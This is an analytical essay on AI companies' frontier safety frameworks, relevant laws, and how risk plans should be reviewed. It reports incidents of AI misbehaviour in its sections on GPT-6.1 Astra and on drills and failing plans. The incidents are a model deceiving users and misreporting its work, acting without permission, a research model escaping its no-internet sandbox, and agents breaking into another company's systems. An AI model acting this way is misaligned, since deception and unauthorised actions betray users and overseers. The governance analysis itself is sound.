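In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially without new research.

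The policies were weak on the parts that connect a threat model to a trigger. Meta scored highest for risk modelling, at 41%, because it publishes scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent. xAI came second with 31% and was the only company to break a biological attack into concrete steps. No company published probabilities for its scenarios. OpenAI put figures on severe harm but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company showed that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the risk below a stated limit.

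Most companies also left out information needed for the lead-time calculation. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less on how often they would test. Anthropic got full marks for specifying both the time and the increase in computing power between tests. Ten companies scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside their own models, such as changes in attackers' skills.

These scores are for documents, and a company may do more or less in practice than it writes down, so they are better evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to than of how safe the company is. SaferAI, which produced the ratings, also develops quantitative risk models and, unsurprisingly, rewards them in its criteria. Other raters put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, while SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead.

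Experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey most strongly rejected the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43) and most strongly supported the statement that outsiders should be able to verify them (1.56). They were more divided on whether capability thresholds should decide when to pause development. The survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good tool, so its results may overstate support for them.

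### What the law requires

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the relevant rules in Europe and California. The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, requires developers to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one.

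California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. It will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

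None of these rules specifies how much risk is too much. The California fine may even discourage developers from making precise promises, because it is easier to show that they kept vague ones.

### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. The company cited safety as its reason, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reports that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did, sometimes misreporting what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

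A capability threshold would not have caught this, because the problem was the model's propensity. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved, giving up less often on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a commercial cost for safety, since it had planned the release for October and was about to hold its annual developer conference. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's policy binds the company. Stelling and colleagues had found that the 2025 version of the policy described how a well-behaved model should act but set no measurable thresholds for that behaviour. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to the next one.

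Results also depend on who does the testing. Before releasing the original Astra, OpenAI described it as its most aligned model yet. In a test that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of doing their task, Astra never tried, while an earlier model did so in 56% of runs. But Mint reports that the British government's AISI found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Both results may be correct, because the situations were different. A developer whose trigger depends on a single propensity test could easily miss this kind of behaviour.

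In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. These changes turn some of the company's judgement into a procedure, though OpenAI still makes most of the decisions itself.

### A pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pausing development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. It said that ambiguous test results had made it hard to convince others of the danger, that the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth, and that no company could reach the strictest security level alone.

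Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report two further arguments. The first is that less careful developers could take the lead if Anthropic paused and its competitors did not. The second is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could force a pause. Any binding trigger creates this incentive, which grows as the required action becomes more burdensome. The best remedy is probably to have someone outside the company interpret the test.

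Williams and Freund mainly criticise the change for making Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a believable warning because it required a sacrifice, whereas a report disclosing high risk will attract less attention. Some people have lost trust in the company's promises, and other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

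The old promise was less firm than many people thought, because an escape clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic has also kept its existing ASL-3 protections and now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund were negative about the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

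They are right about honesty, but Anthropic also gave up the commitment that would have been hardest for it to keep. The risk reports only partly replace it, because Anthropic writes them itself and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

If no company can stop alone without losing too much ground to competitors, companies could promise to stop together. Each would pause at the same threshold if the others did, and an outside body would check the tests. Reuters reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed the idea. Their willingness to commit to a joint trigger would show whether they meant it. Existing policies instead mostly treat competitors as a reason to relax a company's own requirements. Stelling and colleagues warn that when each company measures its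 risk against the others', one company's lower standards can lower everyone's.

### Reviewing the plan

A plan needs fixed dates for review, since there will always be a more urgent task. It also needs reviews after certain events, because a new model or an attack won't wait for the next date. The following routine suits the nine-month example:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every three months, and before each larger training run or release | Repeat the tests, update the doubling time and recalculate the trigger |
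| Within a month of a serious incident or near miss | Add or correct the scenario, and check which safeguard should have stopped it |
| Every six months | Ask experts again about factors that tests don't measure, such as the number of attackers, and recalculate the capability thresholds |
| Every year | Have outsiders audit the plan, and hold a drill to time the response |

Companies that develop AI more slowly could test less often. METR's template requires a full set of tests every six months, or sooner if a new model uses at least four times as much effective computing power as the last one tested. But with tests every six months, the triggers in the 40-hour example would have to fall to 5 and 12.2 hours.

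The drill matters because people can be slow to respond even to a clear alarm. According to Mint, on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. If a developer's safety case assumed that staff would stop such a run within minutes, the developer would have to revise it.

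### Signs of a failing plan

A plan can go out of date while everyone still follows it. One sign is that the best models all score close to 100% on a test, so it can no longer show how far past the threshold they are. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for writing exploits. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts examine the model directly. Developers should start on a harder test well before models reach the top score on the current one, because building it takes time.

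Another sign is that a company rewrites a threshold just as its models reach it. The final version of xAI's policy, from August 2025, dropped the specific capability thresholds in the draft. By then xAI's Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic's new policy replaced a threshold for AI that could do the work of a junior researcher with one for AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the new threshold may already be close, though METR used a different baseline period.

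Some revisions are improvements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its policy as its models approached or crossed the old thresholds, but was also tightening its safeguards. A reviewer can check whether the old threshold would have required an action that the new one doesn't. If so, the company should explain the change publicly. Anthropic revised its policy three more times between April and May 2026 and published a marked-up copy each time, which makes this check much easier.

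A third sign is that the scenarios stay the same after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then cut its training systems off from the internet and used the test's hardest tasks to see whether later models would try something similar. An incident should change a threat model in this way, but in 2025 Stelling and colleagues found that no company had clearly committed to using the results of staged attacks to update its risk models.

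The last sign is a safeguard that doesn't address any scenario in the threat model. Several companies list measures such as refusals and monitoring without tying them to a level of capability, so nobody can tell when a measure must be in place or how strong it must be. A reviewer can test each safeguard by removing it from the threat model and recalculating the risk. If the estimate doesn't change, either the money spent on the safeguard is wasted or it protects against a scenario missing from the model.
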